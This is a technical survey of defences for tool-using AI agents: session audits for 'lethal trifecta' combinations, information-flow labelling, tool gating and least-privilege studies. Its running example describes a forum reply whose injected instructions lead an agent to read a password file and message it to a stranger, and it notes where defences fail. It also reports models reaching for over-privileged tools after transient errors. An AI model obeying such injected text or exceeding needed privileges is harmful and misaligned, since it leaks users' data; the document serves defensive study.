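The list has two forbidden patterns. A data-leak flow combines the first three labels, which together are called the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow combines untrusted content with a destructive tool. One tool can have several labels, so it can match either pattern by itself.

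If the agent can call any tool after any other, the graph is no more informative than checking that all three data-leak labels are present. It helps only if something rules out a sequence, such as a host that blocks M for the rest of the session once W has returned a page. The auditor could then delete the arrow from W to M and any route between them through F, and the leak would disappear from the graph.

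Invariant Labs also proposed adding data to the graph that is recorded while agents run. These records can reveal a sequence the auditor overlooked, but a sequence's absence from them doesn't justify deleting an arrow, because an attacker may cause a sequence that has never occurred before.

A session with four sources of untrusted content, five tools for private data and three public sinks has 4 · 5 · 3 = 60 combinations that could leak private data. Few users would read 60 warnings, so the report is easier to use if it groups them by server or by the change that would fix them.

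### What Agent Scan reports and what it sends to Snyk

Snyk says version 0.5 looks for toxic flows, among other things. Version 0.6 replaces the old issue codes with scored risk indicators, and its description includes prompt injection, exposure to untrusted or private data, destructive capabilities and malicious skills, but not toxic flows or public sinks. An auditor should therefore confirm in Snyk's risk reference that their version still reports combinations. If it doesn't, the indicators can still help with labelling, but the auditor has to add any missing labels and search for the combinations.

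Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* describes an enterprise product that scores each server and skill from 0 to 1,000 in several risk categories. These scores can help a company decide which server to examine first, but each score covers only one server or skill.

Agent Scan runs some checks on the user's computer and others on Snyk's servers. According to the README on TypingMind, it sends Snyk details of the agent application, its MCP server configurations, tool names and descriptions, and the content of skills. It removes secrets such as passwords first, and Snyk says it doesn't store the contents or results of tool calls. The descriptions and skills may still reveal how a company's internal systems work.

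No independent group seems to have measured how often Agent Scan's warnings are right or how many dangers it misses. *Agent Scan* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the program the cautious rating "Assess" and advises teams to test its false-positive rate in their own environment. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) described the method as early-stage. An update in April 2026 kept the "Assess" rating but strongly encouraged teams to use the method, including on skills.

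Snyk's rules make an independent measurement harder. The company treats large-scale scanning through the standard interface as abuse and blocks accounts that do it, so a researcher would need its cooperation to test thousands of servers. Snyk also warns that the output format may change without notice and advises against building production systems on it.

Labels can be broad. For example, Snyk's *scv-scan* (February 2026) scored a skill that checks blockchain programs at 0.80 for exposure to third-party content, because the skill reads a project's code and a stranger might have written it. The warning is sensible if the user downloaded the project, but false if the user wrote all of it.

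### Four ways to label a tool

Suppose W's description reads "Fetches pages from approved sites", and the auditor wants to know whether W could also send data out. The auditor can check this in at least four ways. The comparison below is based on what each method examines, not on a trial of all four on the same servers.

| Method | How it would examine W | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Search the description for words such as "send" or "upload" | Effects that the description leaves out or words differently |
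| Language model | Judge from the description what the tool could do | Effects that the description leaves out, and limits that the code doesn't enforce |
| Source analysis | Check whether the list of sites blocks every path from the model's call to the web request | Code that is unavailable or in an unsupported language, and limits set outside the code |
| Sandbox run | Ask W for a site that isn't on the list and watch for a connection | Effects that the test calls don't trigger |

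Text rules take little computation and always give the same answer, but they are crude. One rule on the Invariant Labs list warns about any description with words such as "important" or "crucial". Many honest developers use those words, and a malicious one can avoid them. A rule that searched for "send" would miss W, because W's description doesn't contain the word.

A language model can handle different wording, and it may take into account that a web address can carry data. But if it is given only the description, it cannot determine whether W's code enforces the list, and Shi and colleagues found in their survey that descriptions are sometimes wrong. The description could also contain instructions aimed at the labelling model, and two models may label the same tool differently.

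Source code analysis, such as Hou and colleagues' MCP-BiFlow, can answer the question about W directly. But for a server on the internet, the auditor may have no code to analyse, or the publisher may be running a different version from the published one.

A sandbox run provides the most direct evidence of a capability. A single connection to an unlisted site would prove that W can send data out. A run with no such connection is much weaker evidence that W can't, because the test may not have tried every route. For example, W might refuse an unlisted address but still follow a redirect to one from a listed page. The test may also miss tools that a server offers only after a real user has logged in.

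None of these methods can reliably determine whether data is private or whether outsiders can write to a source. Both depend on the user's files and accounts, so the user or the company has to supply this information.

An auditor can reasonably begin with descriptions and use the slower methods only for labels that would change the verdict. Until those checks are done, it is safer to assume a disputed capability is present.

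### How one wrong label changes the remedy

Suppose W's publisher removes the fixed list of sites in an update but doesn't change the description. W could then also send data out in the addresses it requests. The scanner's warning for changed descriptions wouldn't appear, because only the code changed.

The session now has two minimal unsafe sets:

P₁ = {W reads untrusted content, F reads private data, M sends data out}

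P₂ = {W reads untrusted content, F reads private data, W sends data out}

An auditor who doesn't know about the update finds only P₁ and may recommend disconnecting M. Disconnecting M would stop the user from messaging colleagues but leave the leak through W. If the auditor then repeats the audit with the same wrong label, the session will be classified as safe.

The opposite mistake would be to label W as able to send data out while its list still worked. The audit would then report that W and F are unsafe even without M. The user might disconnect one of them, although limiting M would have been enough.

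A set of changes R removes every leak in the audit if it removes at least one member of each minimal unsafe set:

R ∩ Pᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

Disconnecting either W or F satisfies this condition, but then the agent can't do what the user asked. The host could instead refuse calls to W for unlisted addresses and limit M to the colleague's address. These two restrictions also satisfy the condition, and the agent could still read the forum, check the configuration file and message the colleague. The "smallest" change is therefore the one that interferes least with the user's task, which may not be the one that affects the fewest servers.

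When many sets overlap, no known method is guaranteed to find the optimal R quickly. For a dozen servers, an auditor can usually test each restriction alone and then in pairs, recomputing the closure each time.

For this session, the report should describe both paths, recommend the two restrictions and give the evidence for each label, so that the user knows whether a claim about W comes from a sandbox run or only from W's description. It should also keep warnings about combinations separate from approvals of single tools, so that the user's approval of W doesn't hide a path that runs through W and F. In Invariant Labs' scanner, a tool the user had whitelisted appeared in green even if the scanner detected a problem with it.

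### Permissions spread over several agents

If a company gave W, F and M to three different agents, each agent's session would pass an audit, but the first agent might save a stranger's instructions in a folder that the second one reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to check for such cases before the agents run.

The company first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, then divisions, departments and single resources. The distance between two permitted actions a and b on different resources is

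d(a, b) = s · 2^(−(2D + 1))

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, and s is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. D is 0 if only the whole organisation contains both. Actions on the same resource have a distance of 0.

Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. For a shared resource, the check draws an arrow from agent A to agent B when

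max d(a, b) ≥ θ

where a is anything A can write, b is anything B can read, and θ is a threshold that the company chooses. For agents that can message each other, the maximum covers all their actions and there can be arrows in both directions, because a reply can carry an injection too.

An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it and the agents it can reach along the arrows are allowed to do. The system passes if it meets all these conditions:

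- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a set budget.
- The company has authorised every arrow.
- No agents can combine their powers in a way that Parisel calls collusion. One form is an agent influencing an approval that gives it access to something. Another is a path of influence that brings together areas the company wants to keep apart.

In Parisel's example, a requesting agent puts evidence in a review queue. A deciding agent reads the evidence, and its approval gives the requesting agent access to a release. The requesting agent can also write a finance report, and the deciding agent can read an engineering policy. The report and the policy share a division at depth 1 and have a sensitivity of 1.75, so their distance is 1.75 · 2⁻³ = 0.21875. This equals the threshold, so the check draws an arrow to show that the requesting agent could manipulate the decision.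 Both agents are well within the budget of 0.5.

The example also shows that removing an unrelated permission can hide a real risk. The engineering policy has nothing to do with the approval, but if the deciding agent loses access to it, the largest distance falls to 1.75 · 2⁻⁵, or about 0.055. The arrow and the warning then disappear, although the requesting agent can still influence the approval of its own request. A threshold of 0 would restore the warning, but the company would then have to authorise every pair of agents that meet. Parisel leaves interactions at the shared resource itself to ordinary access controls.

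Parisel's example is invented, and he does not report testing the model on a real organisation. The model does not account for the order of events, and it assigns the same distance to reading a resource as to deleting it. It also has no label for untrusted content, though an auditor could represent the stranger as another agent allowed to write to the forum.

The calculation is manageable, since 50 agents with 20 permissions each require at most 980,000 comparisons. It is harder to describe the organisation correctly, including which approvals give access to which resources and which areas must be kept separate, and to update that description whenever somebody changes an agent's permissions.

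## The case for following data while the agent runs

An audit done beforehand gives the crash-report session the same verdict whether M later sends a fix to a colleague or passwords to a stranger. Advocates of following the data regard this as the audit's main weakness. An assistant that reads and sends email has the lethal trifecta as soon as the user connects it. If most useful agents are like this, an audit that refuses dangerous combinations will block ordinary work, and users will soon ignore one that only warns. The host should instead wait until private data is about to reach the wrong person, or an outsider's text is about to cause a harmful action, and stop that one call.

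Surapani and colleagues also want hosts to decide about each action instead of granting broad trust at the start. They distinguish an authority graph, which records who gave the agent its powers, from a provenance graph, which records where its information came from. When F opens the password file for the stranger, it has the authority to do so, but the provenance is a problem.

Limiting which tools the agent can use doesn't capture this difference. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

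### Rules about the order of tool calls

The simplest way to check a run is to control which tool can follow which. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a composition policy

ρ : T × T → {allow, deny, audit}

where T is the set of tools. For each pair of tools i and j, the policy determines whether the host allows a call to j after a call to i, denies it, or logs it for audit.

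A company might have good reasons to allow all these pairs:

- W then F, to check a setting after reading advice about it
- F then M, to send a colleague part of a file
- W then M, to tell a colleague what a web page says

The theft in the crash-report session runs W, F and M in that order, so it uses only allowed pairs. The company could deny F then M, but then nobody could use the agent to share part of a file. The definition also leaves open whether "after" means directly after. If it does, denying F then M would do little to prevent the theft, because the agent could read the password file, fetch any web page and then send the message. That sequence contains only the pairs F then W and W then M.

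Tracking the whole run closes this gap. Acharya and Gupta's framework also includes a security automaton, a monitor that updates its state after each call and can allow, suppress or change the next one. For this session, it needs to record only whether the agent has read untrusted content and whether it has read private data. If it blocks M only when both are true, it permits each of the three pairs by itself and prevents the theft whichever read comes first.

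The user's own request also needs W, F and M in that order, so the automaton would block it too. A record of which tools have run doesn't show what a message contains or who will receive it. The framework also labels data, and the host refuses to pass a server any data above that server's clearance. But M has one clearance for all its messages, so this rule doesn't distinguish a message to the colleague from one to the stranger either. Acharya and Gupta haven't implemented or tested the framework, and they describe its coverage of 21 of 23 kinds of attack as theoretical.

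### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label can go. The idea goes back to the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. A label in FIDES can record two things:

- Integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have tampered with it
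- Confidentiality, meaning the set of people who may read it

When a model writes something after reading several sources, the host can't tell which of them it used, so FIDES assumes that it used them all. Text based on x and y is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and its permitted readers are

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

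The host checks these labels before each call that could do harm. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a policy for tools that send data out. It permits a call if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Trusted action: the model decided on the call in a context that contains only trusted data.
- Permitted flow: R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data.

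The first condition lets the user deliberately send private data to somebody new. The second lets the agent keep sending messages after it has read something untrusted. Calls that only read data need no check under this policy, because reading a file doesn't disclose it to anyone outside.

### A permitted run and a blocked run

Suppose the colleague works on the same project and may read its configuration file, while only the user may read the password file. The labels on the context then change like this:

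| Step | The user's task | The stranger's attack |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| W returns the forum thread | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| F returns a file | Configuration file: untrusted, user and colleague may read | Password file: untrusted, only the user may read |
| The model calls M | Recipient is the colleague | Recipient is the stranger |
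| Result of the check | Permitted | Blocked |

The context is untrusted in both runs, so neither message qualifies as a trusted action. The host allows the first message because the colleague is allowed to read everything that could be in it. The second fails both conditions, so the host either refuses it or asks the user.

The check would also block the earlier attack that used a "support" address, because that address isn't among the configuration file's permitted readers. The user wouldn't have to notice that the address came from the forum.

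Permitted flow limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent one, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. The stranger could still get the agent to send the colleague a harmful "fix". The check can also stop legitimate work. If the colleague weren't a permitted reader of the configuration file, the host would block the message the user asked for, because the forum thread had already made the context untrusted.

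### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A host can avoid some of these interruptions by hiding the thread from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the host stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A second model with no tools reads the text when necessary. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, use this pattern.

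For the crash report, the plan could be as follows:

1. Fetch the thread and store it as A.
2. Read the configuration file and store it as B.
3. Have the second model compare A with B, write a message about the fix, and store it as C.
4. Send C to the colleague.

The stranger's reply can influence the wording of C. It can't change the recipient, because the planner took the colleague's address from the user's request and never saw the reply. CaMeL also tags every value with its origin and checks the tags when the agent calls a tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it needs the tags because an attacker who can't choose the tool may still be able to manipulate the data that goes into it. (CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", which has nothing to do with the capabilities in a session audit.)

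This plan works only if the planner knows in advance which file to read. If that information is in the thread, CaMeL can't adapt because, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, its plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but that makes the context untrusted. The planner can also ask the second model for a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer's screen, found that a planner could eventually recover everything in a hidden variable by asking about it repeatedly, and therefore limited the number of calls.

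PRUDENTIA, the 2026 successor to FIDES, gives the planner the labels and the rules so that it can avoid calls that the host would block. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, that one endorsement also covers whatever the injection leads to.

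*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes small programs instead of calling tools directly. Private data arrives in a sealed wrapper, and the compiler rejects any operation on it that has outside effects. A program that tried to send the data over the network wouldn't compile, so it would never run. Unlike FIDES, TACIT doesn't require trusting the model that runs the agent.

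### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, pairs 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments with prompt injections. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its checks switched on. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, while the unprotected agent completed 70% to 98.8%. These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers found that FIDES reduced task completion less with a stronger model.

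AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but a company couldn't derive its labels this way because it wouldn't have a list of future attacks.

CaMeL has a similar record. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own competing system, completed 59 and let some attacks through. The researchers had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

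Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to tracking. A company wouldn't let an unprotected agent send messages or move money freely, so it would have somebody approve those calls. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
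|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and checks only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

This is the best evidence for following data while the agent runs, because it compares tracking with the approval prompts that hosts already use. The count assumes that people approve every harmless call and stop every harmful one. Real users may approve calls without reading them, which would make the first agent less safe than the experiment assumes and strengthen the case for a system that needs fewer approvals.

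PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, without needing any approvals. The ordinary tasks there were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text. Tasks that depend on such text are harder for these systems. Such tasks make up about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of its office tasks, so how much tracking hinders an agent depends heavily on what a company uses it for.

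### How labels spread

A label that applies to the whole context can restrict more and more of a session, a problem known as label creep. If the third of an agent's ten calls reads a private file, the private label applies to that call and the seven after it, even if those seven use nothing from the file.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents that pass information to each other. They measured the loss as

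L = calls with a sensitive label / all calls

For tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central agent raised L by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the five agents that did the work. Direct links keep the label away from agents that would only pass the data on. Dividing the work among more agents or giving the sensitive calls to only a few of them also helped. But somebody has to monitor the links, and if every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

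No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a confidentiality label. They didn't use a language model. They also counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, and a sensitive label does no harm if the call only reads another file.

Declassification still requires judgement. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of PRUDENTIA because whether private data may be released depends on the situation. They preferred to have the user approve individual calls.

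Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50% of label creep this way on an agent that used the small open model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for moderately sensitive data, but relying on estimates gives up the guarantee that is tracking's main advantage over training a model to resist injections.

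### Missing and lost labels

The check is only as good as its written labels and rules. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a tracker for groups of agents. Anyone using it in a new setting must define any additional sources, destinations and release rules before the agents start. FIDES also needs somebody to record who may read each file, and in many companies the file permissions are out of date or too broad.

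A missing label can be worse than an overly strict one. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026, and its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label W, the stranger's reply would count as trusted, and the policy above would allow the message with the passwords as a trusted action. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that default.

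Labels can also disappear when data leaves the host. When F opens the saved forum notes from the earlier example, the stranger's instructions come back with whatever label the host gives to local files, which in Microsoft's example is "trusted". *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the general point that enforcement depends on the information available at the checkpoint. Costa and colleagues' formal model keeps labels on stored data, but a host can do this only for storage it controls. A colleague who edits the notes in another program, or copies them to another computer, may remove the label without knowing it existed.

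Some information also escapes without any labelled text leaving. Costa and colleagues say that an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something from the sequence, and that FIDES doesn't prevent this. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks a plan before running it and labels the plan's decisions. If the agent fetches a page only when a private file contains a certain word, the fetch inherits the file's label. Labelling decisions gives more protection but makes labels spread further.

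FIDES and PRUDENTIA also assume that tool descriptions are honest, so their developers do not promise to stop Croce and South's malicious weather server. The tracker might still block that attack if someone had labelled the bank balance as private and the weather server's tool as one that sends data out.

### Using an audit to decide where to track

All these labels take work, and a session audit can show which ones are needed. If the closure of a session contains no leak or other forbidden outcome, the host doesn't need to track data to prevent one. If it contains a leak, the minimal unsafe sets identify the tools involved. In a session with a dozen servers, the auditor might find that only W, F and M can combine to cause a leak. The developer could then start by checking W's integrity label, the permitted readers of F's files, and the rule for M's recipients.

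Microsoft's advice on when to use FIDES works like a simple session audit. Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that read content from sources the user doesn't fully control, have privileged tools, or handle data of mixed sensitivity, and plain tool calls if all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination. A developer can check these conditions from the capability union before the agent runs.

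An audit can also show where tracking would fail. If a tool runs code with full access to the user's files and the internet, a single call can both read a file and send it out, so the host has no later call to check. The developer would have to refuse the call whenever the context is untrusted, or run the code in a sandbox without access to the private files or the network.

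## The case for giving each session fewer capabilities

When a tool can read a private file and send it out in a single call, the surest remedy is to leave that tool out of the session. An agent can't misuse a capability it doesn't have, even if a stranger's instructions are persuasive and the model misjudges them.

If the host removes at least one member of every minimal unsafe set, the closure calculation shows that no sequence of calls described by the auditor's rules can reach a forbidden outcome. Nobody has to predict the model's behaviour or label each piece of data. The guarantee doesn't cover routes the auditor has overlooked, and it holds only if the host refuses calls to removed tools as well as hiding them from the model.

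### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. It lists three properties that an agent can have:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers not to combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Property [C] is broader than the third part of the trifecta because it includes changes such as deleting a file.

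Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and sends email, which has all three properties. A developer can remove any one of them:

| Property removed | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| [A] | Use the inbox and send mail, but read new messages only from trusted senders |
| [B] | Read any message and send mail, but only in a test environment without real data |
| [C] | Read any message and the inbox, but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |

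The assistant can still send mail in the last row, so "removing" a property can mean limiting it. Restricting server M to the colleague's address would satisfy the rule in the same way.

Some tasks need all three properties at once. Meta says an agent doing such a task should not work autonomously unless it can start a new session with an empty context. If it can't, it needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

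An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In the crash-report example, the agent could read the forum while M was available, and the host could disable M before F opened any file. The stranger's instructions would still be in the context, but the agent would have no way to send the file's contents out. The user would have to write to the colleague without the agent's help.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrustworthy input and the power to change state can together cause harm even without private data. For example, a stranger could get an agent with only W and M to send colleagues bad advice. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the diagram.

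How much harm the rule permits depends partly on what counts as a "sensitive system". If the user's own files count, an agent that reads web pages and can delete those files has all three properties. The bad advice to colleagues is possible whether or not the files count. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

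### Showing tools only when a task needs them

The Rule of Two limits the kinds of capability a session has, but a session can meet this limit and still contain dozens of tools its task doesn't need. Iyer and Babu propose risk-aware causal gating (RACG), which reselects the agent's visible tools before every step.

Each tool needs a contract that states which facts must be true before the tool can run and which facts it makes true. The contract also gives a risk level and, for riskier tools, the facts that authorise their use. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. RACG works as follows:

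1. If the agent has already reached the goal, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads to the goal. Here it is to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it.
3. Select the tools in that sequence that can run now.
4. Hide any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorising facts are missing. The sending tool stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed.
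5. If this leaves no tools, show the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing fact. If there is none, ask the user for help.

The score of a sequence π is

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

where cᵢ is the cost of each tool (1 in the tests), ρᵢ is its risk level, and λ sets how strongly the method avoids risk. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. A single call to a high-risk tool therefore scores 1 + 4λ, and three low-risk calls score 3. With λ = 2 the single call scores 9, so RACG chooses the three safer calls.

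With λ = 0.25, the single call scores only 2, so RACG selects it. If the call is not authorised, the fourth step hides the tool and the task can stall. Setting λ too low therefore makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. In the tests, λ = 0.5 blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised action.

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. They used a simple program in place of a language model, and it followed every injected instruction when the required tool was visible to it.

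| Tools shown at each step | Average number of riskier tools visible | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100% |
| The 10 that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next ones on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five methods. The keyword result illustrates that a tool can be relevant to a request and still be unsafe to show. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same results for the last two methods, 25% and 0%.

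Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, contracts and injections themselves, and they haven't yet tried RACG on an independent benchmark. The 25% reflects the share of tasks in the attack test that had a dangerous shortcut (20 of 80). When they let the injected text forge an authorising fact, RACG also failed in 25% of cases.

RACG wouldn't prevent the theft in the crash-report session. F only reads, so its risk level is low, and the host would show it as soon as the agent needed the configuration file. The stranger's reply could then make the model choose the password file instead. Once the user had confirmed the colleague as recipient, the host would show M too, and the model could enter the stranger's address. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool. To prevent the theft, the host would also have to fix M's recipient and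 limit the files that F can open.

### Finding out which tools a task needs

Writing a contract for every tool is a lot of work. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out which tools a task needs by taking them away in a sandbox and running the task again. They define the necessity of a tool t for a task, given a set S of other available tools, as

N(t | task, S) = P(success with S and t) − P(success with S but not t)

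In one example, an agent with 47 tools from five MCP servers investigates a failed software release and files a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of its runs with full access. Someone choosing tools from usage logs would have had reason to keep the command line, a powerful tool that the task didn't need.

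Trying every set of tools would take too long, so PRISM trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict whether a task will succeed with a given set. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own list of tools. A router picks the role from the user's request before the agent calls any tools. If the router's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user has to approve any others.

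PRISM also chooses each role's tools to limit how far an attacker could get from the worst possible starting point. For a set of tools m and a first compromised tool e, the exposure is

exposure(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

where Reach(e, m) is the set of tools the attacker can reach from e and H is the set of all high-risk tools. The researchers tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks. They compared it with CaMeL and with Progent, which enforces written rules about tool calls:

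| System | Tasks completed | Average number of usable tools | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, while task success fell by 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In AgentDojo's injection tests, the agent carried out a high-risk action in 6.1% of cases with PRISM and 58.2% with full access.

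These results come from 2024 models, including GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would succeed or fall for an injection. The ranking of the systems also depends on the set-up, since CaMeL did much worse in SecureClaw's test.

A role with low exposure can still contain a forbidden pattern. The crash report needs W, F and M, so a correct role for it would contain all three. On two of the benchmarks, Luo and colleagues counted tools that write, send or execute as high-risk, but not tools that only read. By that standard M would be the only high-risk tool in the role, and the exposure would be low even though the stranger could still steal the passwords. An auditor should therefore compute the closure of each role after PRISM has reduced it.

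PRISM can also miss connections between tools. It detects them by matching data types and by finding text that one tool returns and another later receives word for word. In a check of 200 cases, it missed seven connections. In all seven, the model had reworded a credential when passing it on.

### Whether models limit themselves

A host might not need to hide powerful tools if models avoided them on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, and the researchers counted how often a model called a more powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

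Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%. It chose the powerful tool immediately in five of these, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Temporary errors are common in real systems, so a model that looks careful when everything works may be less careful in practice.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and added a label to each tool's description. The label said whether the tool could read, write or administer, and gave its privilege a cost from 1 to 10. Some runs also had an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

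| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early use, but mostly because the model now tried all the standard tools before turning to a powerful one. A second call to any standard tool would have worked. Labels and instruction together did much better, though the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Control labels about response time didn't reduce early use on any model.

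Agents that held back from using powerful tools sometimes completed fewer tasks. With both labels and instruction, Qwen3.5-397B's completion rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a powerful tool too early, but without extra help it finished only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually tried each standard tool once and then reported the failure. Some users would prefer a reported failure to an agent that finishes the job with administrator access.

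When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the cost labels with random numbers, most of the benefit remained on two small models. This is reassuring about honest labeling mistakes, but it also suggests that models follow wrong labels. The researchers therefore want labels to come from a source that the agent's input can't change, and they regard labels as an addition to enforcement.

Training can teach a model more restraint. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to finish tasks using only the authority they required. On 500 tasks kept out of training, the best of three training runs raised the model's rate of safe success from 64.36% to 98.48%. The other two runs reached about 86% on a smaller test. Tu and Tu say that this training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

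The tests with six interchangeable tools also don't cover the problem of combinations. For the crash report, no weaker substitute for M could reach the colleague, and M would have the same label whether or not the session included W and F.

### Splitting the crash-report session

The user can keep all three servers if no session has all three. Session 1 has only W and reads the forum. Session 2 has F and M, checks the configuration file and writes to the colleague. Both start from the user's own request, and neither has access to the other's context.

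Session 2 still needs the forum's recommendation. The host can give session 1 a form with two fields, one for a setting from a list of 20 and one for a whole number from 1 to 600. If session 1 returns "timeout" and "30", the host checks that both entries are allowed and then passes them to session 2 as a suggestion.

The stranger can influence which of the 20 · 600 = 12,000 possible answers session 2 receives. A bad answer could lead the agent to recommend a harmful timeout, so the colleague should still check the advice. But no answer can contain the name of the password file or the stranger's address.

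If session 1 passes on a written summary instead, the leak becomes possible again, just as it is when a user disconnects W after the agent has read the stranger's reply. The stranger could use the reply to tell the model to end its summary with a request to send the password file to a "support" address. Session 2 would then receive that request as text in its context, next to the user's instructions.

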